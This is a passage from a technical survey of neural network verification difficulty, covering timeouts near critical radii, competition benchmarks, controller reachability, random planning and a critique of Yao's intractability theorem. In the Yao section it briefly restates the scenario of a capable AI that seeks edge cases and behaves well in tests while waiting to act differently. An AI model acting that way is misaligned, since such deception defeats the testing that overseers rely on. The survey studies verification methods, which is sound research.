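| NeuralSAT | 188 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 25 | 0 | 40 | 14 | 19 |
| Marabou | 122 | 41 | 5 | 57 | 2 | 19 |
| nnenum | 102 | 45 | 1 | 77 | Unsupported | 24 |

The totals partly reflect which kinds of network each program can read, so the last two columns are more useful for comparing methods. NeuralSAT did best near the critical radius but proved fewer than half of the neuron-pair problems, while PyRAT proved all of them. As with XORSAT, a problem that is difficult for one method can be easy for another.

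Very small margins also cause wrong answers. At 99.9% of the exact critical radius, several verifiers reported violations that don't exist, mainly because of rounding tolerances. Tests on networks with real violations revealed a more serious bug that made one verifier declare violated specifications safe. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

Troxell and colleagues also varied one quantity at a time on networks whose units raise a weighted sum to a power. Here the buffer is the distance between the edge of the permitted region and a known point where the classification changes, which was always 0.02 from the original input. They ran α,β-CROWN on five inputs per setting for up to 300 seconds each. It proved robustness for all five with a buffer of 0.005, four with 0.001, and one with 0.0001. With the buffer at 0.005, raising the power from 16 to 22 reduced the number proved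 from five to two. It still proved all five when they gave the network 300 inputs instead of 50, or 500 hidden units instead of 50. The robustness label for these networks comes from a numerical search that found no violation, not from a proof.

As the buffer shrank, fewer runs succeeded, but the successful ones did not become slower. They took 6 to 10 seconds on average at every setting, while the others were still unfinished after 300 seconds. Five inputs per setting are too few to tell whether the difficulty jumps or rises steeply but continuously through the range from 10 to 300 seconds.

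### Predicting which runs will time out

In their work on stopping verifiers early, Kaulen and colleagues found a similar split between runs that finish quickly and runs that time out. On one benchmark of small image classifiers, each of their three verifiers solved only 11 to 15 of 500 problems between the ten-second mark and the ten-minute limit. Most of the others were either solved almost at once or still unsolved at the limit.

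The method checks each run every ten seconds and stops it if a statistical model predicts with at least 99% confidence that it will time out. Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, the method identified an average of 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped an average of 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. These early stops produced the 64% average saving in running time.

The share of problems solved, either by proving the property or finding a violation, varied widely between the 11 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 979 of 980 problems on a small convolutional digit classifier and 193 of 500 on the benchmark just described. The share also varied between verifiers on the same problems. On a fully connected network with layers of 100 units, α,β-CROWN solved 90%, VeriNet 60% and Oval 45%. Part of the variation between benchmarks arises because some sets exclude problems that an attack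 or a first bound can settle.

The most informative predictors described the search itself, such as how many branches it had created and how good its current bound was. The first bounds and the result of the attack mattered mainly early in a run. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, probably because it limits the full depth of the search tree and, as Kaulen and colleagues suggest, ten minutes is too short to reach that depth.

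Predicting the exact running time was much harder. The researchers predicted it once per run, after ten seconds, and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For α,β-CROWN, R² was 0.88 on one benchmark but below zero on others, and they concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful. They also trained a separate timeout model for each benchmark and verifier, so their results don't give a common scale of difficulty like clause density.

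### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can change how much work a proof takes. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a reward for keeping each neuron in the same state, on or off, across nearby inputs. For each training image, their method searches for a nearby image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The method compares the values entering each layer rather than the neurons' states, because a state jumps between on and off and so gives no useful gradient.

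Fewer neurons are then unstable, so bounds are tighter and the verifier has fewer to split. On networks with 160,000 to 2.4 million parameters, Liu and colleagues report speedups of up to 450% without loss of accuracy. They add that earlier methods often work only near the radius used in training, and that ordinary adversarial training makes networks more robust but not easier to verify.

This is consistent with unstable neurons playing only a minor role in predicting timeouts, because Kaulen and colleagues compared different inputs to the same network, whereas Liu and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways. The number of unstable neurons may not help much in predicting which image will be difficult to verify, even though reducing it across the whole network makes most images easier.

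In tests by Deng and colleagues, two networks looked about equally robust to attack, but proofs of robustness succeeded more than twice as often on one of them. The first was a fully connected digit classifier with 1,000 neurons, and the second was the same classifier retrained against changes to a few pixels, using a method designed to support certification. At a budget of six pixels, the attack failed on 59 images for the original network and 60 for the retrained one. FocusBranch proved robustness for 13 of the 59 and 29 of the 60.

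### Do these slowdowns amount to a phase transition?

The verifier experiments only partly supply two of the four marks of a phase transition, a control parameter and a defined ensemble. They do not test the other two, a narrowing window and a growing peak in computation.

The perturbation radius, pixel budget and confidence threshold are easy to read from a specification. However, the values at which the verifier's answer changes differ between images and networks, whereas almost all large random 3-SAT formulas change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at about the same density. Dividing the radius by each image's critical radius, where the answer changes, would put the change at the same value for every image, but the critical radius isn't known in advance.

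Choosing test images at random defines an ensemble of inputs for one network, not an ensemble of networks. The benchmarks contain only a few networks, with different architectures and training methods, and there is no common rule for generating a larger network of the same kind.

For a single image, the change happens at one critical radius, whatever the size of the network, because a violation within one radius is also within every larger radius. Any narrowing can therefore only appear across many images and networks, as a smaller spread of critical radii relative to their typical size. None of these six studies reports how that relative spread changes with network size.

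These studies also don't report whether the peak in computation grows. Time limits hide its full height, since a run that needs two hours and one that needs a century both count as timeouts. Bosman and colleagues' network with four hidden layers had the highest share of timeouts, at 75%, but their network with two hidden layers had a lower share than mnist-net, and the tested radii differed. Troxell and colleagues found that wider networks took no longer, but they used a buffer large enough for every proof to succeed, so their result is little evidence of what happens close to the critical radius. Kaulen and colleagues leave it to future work to model how running time scales.

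Researchers could measure both with existing tools. They might train 20 networks at each of five widths, from 32 to 512 units per layer, with the same data, depth and training method. For each of 20 images per network, they would use a verifier to raise the lower bound on the critical radius and an attack to reduce the upper bound until the two were within 1% of each other. At each width, they would find the radii at which 10% and 90% of the images have a violation. The window would be narrowing if the distance between these radii, divided by the median critical radius, kept shrinking as the networks grew.

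To measure the peak, they would run the verifier at ten fixed multiples of each image's critical radius, from 0.5 to 2, and count the subproblems it examines. Counting subproblems makes the result less dependent on hardware. Medians would stay meaningful as long as fewer than half the runs timed out. They would have to keep images whose critical radius they couldn't bracket, and record the work done as a lower bound on difficulty. Dropping those images would remove the hardest cases and flatten the peak.

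This second part would take 20,000 runs, or at most about 3,300 hours of computing with a ten-minute limit. Kaulen and colleagues used roughly a third of that time to collect their data. Repeating the runs with a different kind of verifier, and with attacks switched off, would test whether the peak comes from the problem or from one method. Fitting any growth curve to the four smaller widths and checking it against the largest would also be wise, because early estimates from small 3-SAT formulas extrapolated badly.

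The two measurements could lead to different conclusions. In random ReLU networks, the spread of critical radii doesn't shrink relative to their typical size, and the same may be true of trained networks. If the peak grew while the window stayed equally wide, larger networks would be harder to verify near their critical radii, but we couldn't use a single radius to predict where the difficulty begins.

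## How close are real specifications to the point where the answer changes?

Because verifiers time out mostly near the critical radius, their usefulness depends on how many real specifications lie close to it. The annual verification competition has published thousands of specifications from aviation, power grids, robotics and image recognition. These only partly answer the question, because contributors often choose difficult problems on purpose.

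### What the competition's specifications require

Kaulen and colleagues report results for 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The aircraft benchmark covers ten properties of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. Its 45 networks turn five numbers describing the aircraft's situation into one of five turn advisories. When researchers first checked these properties, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

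Several benchmarks concern controllers. One requires a proof that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, using a learned, energy-like function that must keep decreasing. Another contains neural certificates of the kind that Britain's Safeguarded AI programme hopes to use. Each certificate must show, for every state in a bounded space, that the system respects its safety constraints and that a safe state never leads to an unsafe one.

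The power-grid networks predict how to run generators for a given demand. Their specifications limit how badly a prediction may violate physical and engineering constraints when demand changes slightly.

The text benchmark checks small classifiers that recognise medical queries or questions about whether the speaker is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark takes many rewordings and draws the smallest box around their points. The classifier must give the same answer everywhere in that box. Most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so a violation there need not mean that any real rewording fools the classifier.

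The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won the competition. "Undecided" covers every problem it failed to settle within the limit.

| Specification | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 80 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
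| Power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 68.5% | 19% | 12.5% |
| Images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN left 124 of 2,699 problems (4.6%) undecided, and all 124 concerned image classifiers. The number of parameters explains little about which problems were left undecided. The verifier settled every problem on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left undecided more than a third of those on two vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow only one pixel to change.

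Another verifier may solve a problem that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided. König, Bosman and colleagues found in 2024 that no single verifier was best on every robustness problem and that different verifiers complemented one another. The undecided shares in the table are therefore upper limits on the shares that all the verifiers together would leave undecided.

Only the benchmark built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables has a known connection to a satisfiability threshold. α,β-CROWN and two other verifiers solved all 100 problems. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only 9 of the 50 safe cases, as one might expect if proving that a formula is unsatisfiable is harder than finding a solution. The formulas are small enough for the best tools to solve, even though many of the unsatisfiable ones probably lie close to the threshold.

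### The July 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next competition grew to 30 benchmarks and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came second. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple came ninth of 13. It runs an attack, then computes bounds without splitting, and stops if neither resolves the problem. One reason for entering it was to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, since any problem it can solve has either an easily found violation or a comfortable margin.

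The organisers also changed how they treat answers that depend on rounding. In 2025 they had found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one computer and satisfy it on another. The verifier NNV, whose method for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, declared 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 specifications safe. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, 19 of those verdicts counted as wrong.

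Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it violates the exact specification when the organisers run the network with fixed software. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the details of the arithmetic, so the point where the answer changes is slightly imprecise for such a case. But a borderline counterexample doesn't imply a borderline specification, because an attack can stop at the first violation it finds, even if much worse ones exist.

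### How designers choose difficult problems

The vision-transformer benchmark uses the same radius, 1/255 of the pixel range, for every image. Its designers made it difficult by discarding every image on which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found a violation and every image for which a quick bound already gave a proof. The 37.5% undecided share is therefore the failure rate on images that neither simple method could settle, and it is weak evidence of how often verification fails on an ordinary image.

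The CIFAR-100 set also leaves out images that a quick bound could prove robust, but it retains some with known violations to catch verifiers that give false proofs. For the power-flow set, the size of the change in demand and the permitted error were adjusted until a simple attack no longer found a violation.

OVAL21, an older image benchmark, controls the distance to the boundary more directly. Each image has its own radius, set between a lower and an upper bound on that image's critical radius so that every case is challenging. OVAL21 scores are useful for comparing verifiers, but they don't show how many specifications would fall in this difficult range if someone chose the radius for another reason.

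Problems can also become harder without moving closer to the boundary. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The critical radius and the margin stay the same, but the verifier has more cases to examine, so a timeout is weak evidence that a specification was nearly false. On 220 problems from 2025, some original and some rewritten, α,β-CROWN solved 78%, while nnenum, which had solved every aircraft problem, solved 11%.

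Other designers fixed the size of the permitted change without looking for the boundary, and specifications set this way can fall far from it on either side. A traffic-sign benchmark uses three random test images for each of three networks, with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 for each image. α,β-CROWN found violations in 43 of the 45 cases and proved none, so most of these radii were evidently well above the critical one. In the text benchmark, the rewordings determine the size of each box, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases within 20 seconds each.

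### Timeouts on unselected problems

The most informative figures come from the preparation of a 2026 benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs easier, using all 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out.

That average includes images that need no search because a network misclassifies them even unaltered. Leaving them out better shows how often a real robustness question goes unanswered. In the table, the violated share is what remains of the correctly classified images after subtracting proofs and timeouts.

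| Data and radius | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Violated | Timed out | Timeouts among correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
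| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 9.6% |

Across all six networks, the verifier left about 8% of the questions about correctly classified images unanswered. The resulting benchmark has 60 difficult problems. A designer could produce any failure rate from zero to 100% with the same networks and verifier by choosing which images to keep.

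Even a modest timeout rate can prevent a useful comparison between networks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of all images, depending on how many of the timed-out images are robust. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

Verifiers are also used on questions that nobody selected for difficulty, as in circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In a February 2026 study that used verification for this purpose, 1% to 5% of the runs in the main experiments timed out, with a limit of only 45 seconds. This is close to the rate in Kaulen's unselected sample, but the questions, networks and time limits differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

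### How critical radii are distributed

The number of specifications near the boundary depends on how critical radii vary between inputs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured this variation in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using 12 fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. They tested each network on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any it misclassified. For each of the resulting 2,301 combinations of network and image, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, allowing an hour for each run. In all but 61 cases (2.6%), they could place the critical radius between two neighbouring values on the grid.

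For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution of critical radii, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Under that distribution, a critical radius of half the median is about as common as one of twice the median. With at most 100 images per test, the test could have missed a moderate departure from this shape, particularly among the rare images with very small radii.

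The researchers found no significant difference between training and test images. If this holds more widely, a developer could measure critical radii on a sample and estimate how many new inputs would have critical radii close to a proposed radius.

To illustrate such an estimate with invented numbers, suppose the critical radii have a median of 0.02 and their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the specification uses radius 0.02, an input is close to the boundary when its critical radius is within 10% of that, between 0.018 and 0.022. On the logarithmic scale, these limits are 0.21 standard deviations below the median and 0.19 above it, so about 16% of inputs are close to the boundary.

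| Specified radius (invented example) | Inputs that are robust | Inputs with a critical radius within 10% of the specified one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.04 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.08 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Close cases are most common when about half the inputs are robust, and rare when nearly all or almost none are. A smaller spread also makes them more common. At the median radius, the share of close cases would be about 31% if the standard deviation were 0.25, and 8% if it were 1.

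If a developer promises robustness on every input in a large set, whether the promise holds depends on the input with the smallest critical radius. With the same invented distribution, the smallest radius among 1,000 inputs would typically be about 0.004, a fifth of the median. A sample of 100 images is a poor basis for estimating this value, which depends on the extreme lower end of the distribution.

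### Where the log-normal shape fails

Bosman and colleagues then tested networks after adversarial training, which is training on inputs altered to mislead the network. On test images, a log-normal distribution had fitted both of the original fully connected digit classifiers, but it did not fit any of their four adversarially trained versions.

Traffic-sign classifiers showed nearly the opposite. On test images, critical radii did not fit a log-normal distribution for either conventionally trained network, but did for three of the four adversarially trained ones. The fit also failed for five of six convolutional digit classifiers, some of which were conventionally trained. Critical radii are therefore not always log-normal, so a developer would have to measure their distribution for each new network.

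For many of these networks, the measured critical radii are themselves doubtful. On the six convolutional digit classifiers, the verifier left at least one radius around the boundary unresolved for 73% to 100% of the test images. The average gap between the largest radius it proved safe and the smallest at which it found a violation ranged from 0.006 to 0.053, on a grid with a spacing of only 0.002. Bosman and colleagues caution that such wide gaps leave the true shape of the distribution uncertain. For these networks, a specification 10% away from the critical radius might be as hard to settle as one at the boundary.

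### Accuracy and robustness

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to its critical radii. Bosman and colleagues measured these radii for two versions of a convolutional network from earlier research, one trained conventionally and the other with strong adversarial training. Both versions classified about 99% of test images correctly, but the adversarially trained one had much larger critical radii. Researchers also reported in January 2026 that networks with near-identical accuracy can differ widely in certified robustness, the share of inputs on which a verifier proves the answer stable. A specification that is true by a wide margin for one network may therefore be false for another that is equally accurate on ordinary inputs.

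Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on the radius. On training images at radius 0.012, one fully connected digit classifier was robust on every image it classified correctly, while another was robust on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. A benchmark that used only one of these radii would be misleading about at least one of the networks.

Which images are close to the boundary also depends partly on the network. The researchers ranked the same images by critical radius on different networks. The correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. A developer who replaces a network with a new version would therefore have to find the difficult inputs again.

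### Do specifications drift towards the boundary?

Specifications will arguably move towards the boundary over time, because developers want to claim the strongest guarantee they can. A company that has proved robustness at radius 0.01 has a reason to try 0.011, then 0.012, until the verifier fails. The published claim would lie at the limit of what the verifier can prove, which may be well below the critical radius if the verifier's bounds are loose. Better verifiers would bring such claims closer to the boundary.

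Certified accuracy, a score for image classifiers, creates a similar incentive. It counts the images on which a verifier proves the network robust at a fixed radius, such as 2/255. Extra margin doesn't raise the score, and making a network more robust often reduces its ordinary accuracy. Developers who optimise this score may therefore end up with many images whose critical radii are only slightly above the fixed one.

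Kaulen's results give this argument limited support. At radius 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, and verification timed out on it more than twice as often. But at 8/255, verification timed out equally often on both networks. The wide network's extra units may also have made its proofs harder for reasons unrelated to the margin.

Safety engineering, by contrast, tends to keep specifications away from the point where the answer changes. An engineer normally starts with what the application requires and adds a safety margin, as a bridge designer does by allowing for loads heavier than any expected lorry. If sensor noise could shift an input by 0.005, the engineer might look for a network whose median critical radius is 0.02. In the invented distribution, only 0.3% of inputs would then be close to the boundary. About 0.3%, including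 some of those same inputs, would still violate the specification, so a margin at the median doesn't guarantee safety for every input.

Such a reserve may reduce accuracy. One adversarial training method increased the critical radii of a digit classifier but lowered its test accuracy from 94% to 78%. A different method increased both the radii and the accuracy. Adversarial training also made the boundary harder to locate for another digit classifier, raising the share of test images with an unresolved radius near the boundary from 5% to between 31% and 35%. But those unresolved radii lie around the new, larger critical radius, so they need not affect a specification that stays at the old one.

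The argument from safety margins seems stronger where the application sets the requirement, as with sensor noise in an aircraft controller, because a developer gains little by proving more than the application needs. Developers have more incentive to approach the boundary when they publish robustness scores. A developer could also reduce a safety margin later by keeping the same specification but accepting a less robust network for better accuracy.

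## Does verification become intractable as agents grow more capable?

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so a specification for it covers whole sequences of events. It may require that a car never come too close to the one ahead, or that a robot reach a goal within six seconds without touching an obstacle. To check such a requirement, a verifier has to track the agent and its world model together over time.

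The world model for a controller, which steers a physical system, is usually a set of differential equations. The controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and holds its output constant in between. The verifier starts from a set of possible initial states. For each later moment, it computes a reachable set, which must contain every state the system could be in. If no reachable set contains a forbidden state, the controller is safe in that model.

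### How errors accumulate over steps

Computed reachable sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a number x starts between −1 and 1, and the controller adds −x/2 to it at each step. Each step halves x, so after ten steps x is within 0.001 of zero. A verifier that uses interval bounds ignores the fact that the correction depends on x. In the first step, it adds a number between −1 and 1 to a number between −½ and ½, and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The bound grows by half at every step, reaching about ±58 after ten steps.

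Splitting the initial range helps, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. Keeping the bound within ±1 takes 58 pieces for ten steps and about 3,300 for twenty. If the state had 12 numbers and each needed 58 pieces, there would be about 10²¹ combinations. But a verifier that records the relation between x and the correction gets the exact answer without splitting. Real tools therefore carry such relations from step to step, but must approximate them when the network or the equations are nonlinear.

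### Results from the 2026 ARCH competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. For 21 of the 23 problems in the benchmarks, at least one tool found a proof or a violation. The table shows the most informative cases for three of the tools. It omits the fourth, immrax, which assumes that the controller acts continuously and so analyses slightly different systems.

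| Problem | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance | 50 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 50 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | No verdict |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | No verdict | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard controller | 30 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
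| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust controller | 30 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | No verdict | Not reported | No verdict |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | No verdict | Not reported |

Finding violations took much less time than the hardest proofs. The tools found every violation in under seven seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour to prove a property of the quadrotor. To do so, it divided the starting set into 1,024 parts. CORA proved the same property about a hundred times faster, and JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundred times smaller in each of six dimensions. The difficulty depends heavily on the method, as it does for single networks.

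The pole benchmark shows how frequent decisions can make verification harder. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and for the last two seconds the pole's angle and the cart's position must stay within 0.001 of their targets. If each of the 500 decisions made the reachable set 1% too wide, and nothing reduced the excess, the final set would be about 145 times as wide as it should be. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because the control steps are so frequent. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

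The docking problem remains unsolved, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a nonlinear speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches its target. The narrow margin may also matter, since the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403, which puts some starting states within 2% of a violation. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, the tool proved the property in seven seconds with the same nonlinear limit.

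The world model also affects what the proofs mean. In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot can often choose among three accelerations each second, so ten seconds allow up to 59,049 sequences. The tools checked only sequences in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the worst one. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved safety, because a controller that acts continuously behaves differently from one that acts every 0.05 seconds.

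The competition can't show whether difficulty has a threshold, because people chose the 12 benchmarks by hand and there is no rule for generating larger ones of the same kind. The benchmarks are also the same as in 2025, and the verdicts have hardly changed since.

### Random planning problems

The closest counterpart of random 3-SAT for agents is random planning. A planning problem consists of true/false state variables, a starting state, a goal and a list of operators. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which set some of the variables. If the goal is a forbidden state, an agent that may use any operator in any order is safe exactly when no plan reaches that state.

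Planning is probably harder than SAT in the worst case. Bylander proved that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One reason is that a plan can be very long. If 40 variables work like the digits of a binary counter, going from all zeros to all ones takes about a trillion steps. The sequence of actions that leads an agent to a violation may therefore be too long to write down, unlike the single input that shows a violation by one network.

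Bylander also began the study of random planning problems in 1996. According to Rintanen's *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (2004), Bylander showed that as the number of operators increases, these problems go from almost never having a plan to almost always having one. Very simple algorithms could solve nearly all problems away from this transition, but Bylander did not test realistic planners on the hard problems near it.

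The ratio of operators to variables is a poor control parameter in Bylander's model. With two random effects per operator and a ratio of c, the probability that no operator produces a given goal condition is about e^(−c), or 5% when c is 3. If the goal fixes every variable, a problem with 20 variables has about one such condition on average, and one with 1,000 variables has about 50. For this uninteresting reason, large problems almost never have a plan at any fixed ratio. Rintanen therefore proposed a model in which every possible effect occurs about equally often.

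Rintanen generated problems with three preconditions and two effects per operator, and a goal that reverses every variable. With 20 variables, plans began to appear at about two operators per variable and almost always existed slightly above six. The transition was steeper with 40 and 60 variables, although the tests for those sizes may have missed some plans. Difficulty peaked at about two operators per variable, where few problems had plans, rather than where half did. The planner FF solved nearly all solvable problems with 20 variables within ten minutes, but only 4.3% of the hardest solvable ones with 40.

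These running times are for finding plans, which here means finding violations. None of the three planners had an effective general method for proving that no plan exists. For that, Rintanen used a fourth program that works through the reachable states. It took up to about two minutes with 20 variables, which allow about a million states, and was too slow for larger problems. The experiments give a control parameter, a defined ensemble and good evidence of a narrowing window, but they don't measure how hard it is to prove an agent safe.

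If one measures capability by the number of operators, the hard cases for verification in this model lie at intermediate capability. An agent with very few operators can't reach the forbidden state, and Rintanen presumes that this is usually easy to prove. An agent with many operators can almost always reach it, and planners quickly find a sequence of operators that does so. But a trained agent uses only some of the action sequences open to it, so proving that it never chooses a harmful one also requires analysing the network that selects its actions.

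### Random automata

Engineers often express a requirement about how a system behaves over time as an automaton, a machine that reads a record of events symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol may lead to several next states, and the machine accepts if any route ends in an accepting state. Checking whether such an automaton accepts every possible record is a simplified form of checking whether every behaviour of a program meets its specification. The direct method converts the automaton into a deterministic one, which has a single route for each record but may need up to 2ⁿ states where the original had n.

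In *Experimental Evaluation of Classical Automata Constructions*, Tabakov and Vardi (2005) generated automata at random because most industrial specifications are confidential. They mainly varied the transition density, the average number of transitions that leave a state for each symbol. As the density rises, the probability that the automaton accepts every input increases smoothly, without a sharp threshold. But the minimal equivalent deterministic automaton is largest at a density of about 1.25, so constructing it takes the most work there. Hard regions and sharp thresholds can therefore occur separately, as they also do in random 2-SAT, which has a sharp threshold but no hard region.

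The height of such a peak again depends on the algorithm. *Antichains for the Automata-Based Approach to Model-Checking* presents a method for automata that read infinite records, which are needed for systems that never stop. The method avoids building the whole deterministic machine, and on the difficult random instances it was several orders of magnitude faster than the standard methods.

### Yao's verification threshold

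In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verification becomes intractable as AI grows more capable. More capable systems can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer failures. They can also represent more complicated behaviour, which makes their safety exponentially harder to verify. At some point, according to Yao, verifying the required level of safety becomes infeasible. Yao concludes from this and four other barriers that safe and highly capable machine learning is impossible.

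Yao's central theorem, the "Sharp Verification Threshold", concerns how hard it is to check a policy's error rate. A policy is a rule that maps each input to an output, and its error rate is the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. Yao assumes that the policy reads m bits and can represent any true/false formula on them. According to the theorem, checking whether the error rate is within a tolerance ε is coNP-complete whenever ε is below 2^(−m).

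The proof uses the tautology problem, which asks whether a formula is true for every assignment of its variables. Given a formula with m variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on an input if the formula is true there and unsafely otherwise. The policy is always safe exactly when the formula is a tautology. If the formula isn't a tautology, the policy acts unsafely on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so its error rate is at least 2^(−m). A verifier with a tolerance below 2^(−m) could therefore recognise tautologies.

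The argument is sound for zero tolerance and agrees with the earlier proofs that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. But 2^(−m) is the smallest nonzero error rate, so any tolerance below it allows no unsafe inputs. The theorem involves no random policies and no parameter at which typical policies change from easy to hard to verify.

Exact verification also remains hard above 2^(−m). Suppose we add an input bit to Yao's policy that acts as a switch, and make the policy unsafe whenever the switch is on. The policy then fails on exactly half its inputs if the formula is a tautology and on more than half if it isn't. Deciding whether the error rate exceeds 50% is therefore as hard as deciding whether the original policy was perfectly safe. The problem becomes easier only if an approximate answer is enough.

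Yao proposes a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for high-stakes systems and claims that it falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The inequality implies the opposite, because 2^(−m) exceeds 10⁻⁹ only when m, the number of input bits, is at most 29. A policy with 29 input bits has about 537 million inputs, which a computer could check in nine minutes at a million per second. With 30 bits, the theorem no longer applies to this tolerance. For a policy that reads 1,000 bits, it would apply only to tolerances below about 10⁻³⁰¹.

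An appendix states, without proof, another threshold for policies whose unsafe behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. A related construction makes the policy unsafe whenever the first bit of a pseudorandom function's output is 1. That policy is unsafe on about half its inputs, so ten random tests would reveal a violation with a probability of about 99.9%, contrary to Yao's argument that detecting the unsafe behaviour requires breaking the cryptography.

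### Worst-case inputs and worst-case policies

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may have little bearing on typical systems. Programmers use Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, even though it is slow on a few inputs, because it is fast on most. Yao replies that a capable AI is a powerful optimiser, so if its goals differ from ours, it will look for edge cases instead of meeting them by chance. It may also behave well in tests while waiting for an opportunity to act differently. Good average behaviour therefore offers little reassurance when a single failure could be catastrophic.

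This is a strong argument for covering every input, which formal specifications already do, but it doesn't show that the policy itself will be hard to verify. The coNP-hardness proof concerns the hardest policy to verify that anyone could submit. An agent that looks for dangerous situations makes rare violations more likely, but that doesn't make its network encode a difficult tautology. A robot that tries hard to exceed its speed limit is still easy to verify if a mechanical governor keeps its motor below that limit.

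### Ruling out common violations by sampling

If a small error rate is acceptable, random testing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the agent. Suppose that the true violation rate is at least ε. The probability that n independent tests all pass is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to run

n = ln(1/δ)/ε

tests without finding a violation. At 99% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 4.605.

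| Violation rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
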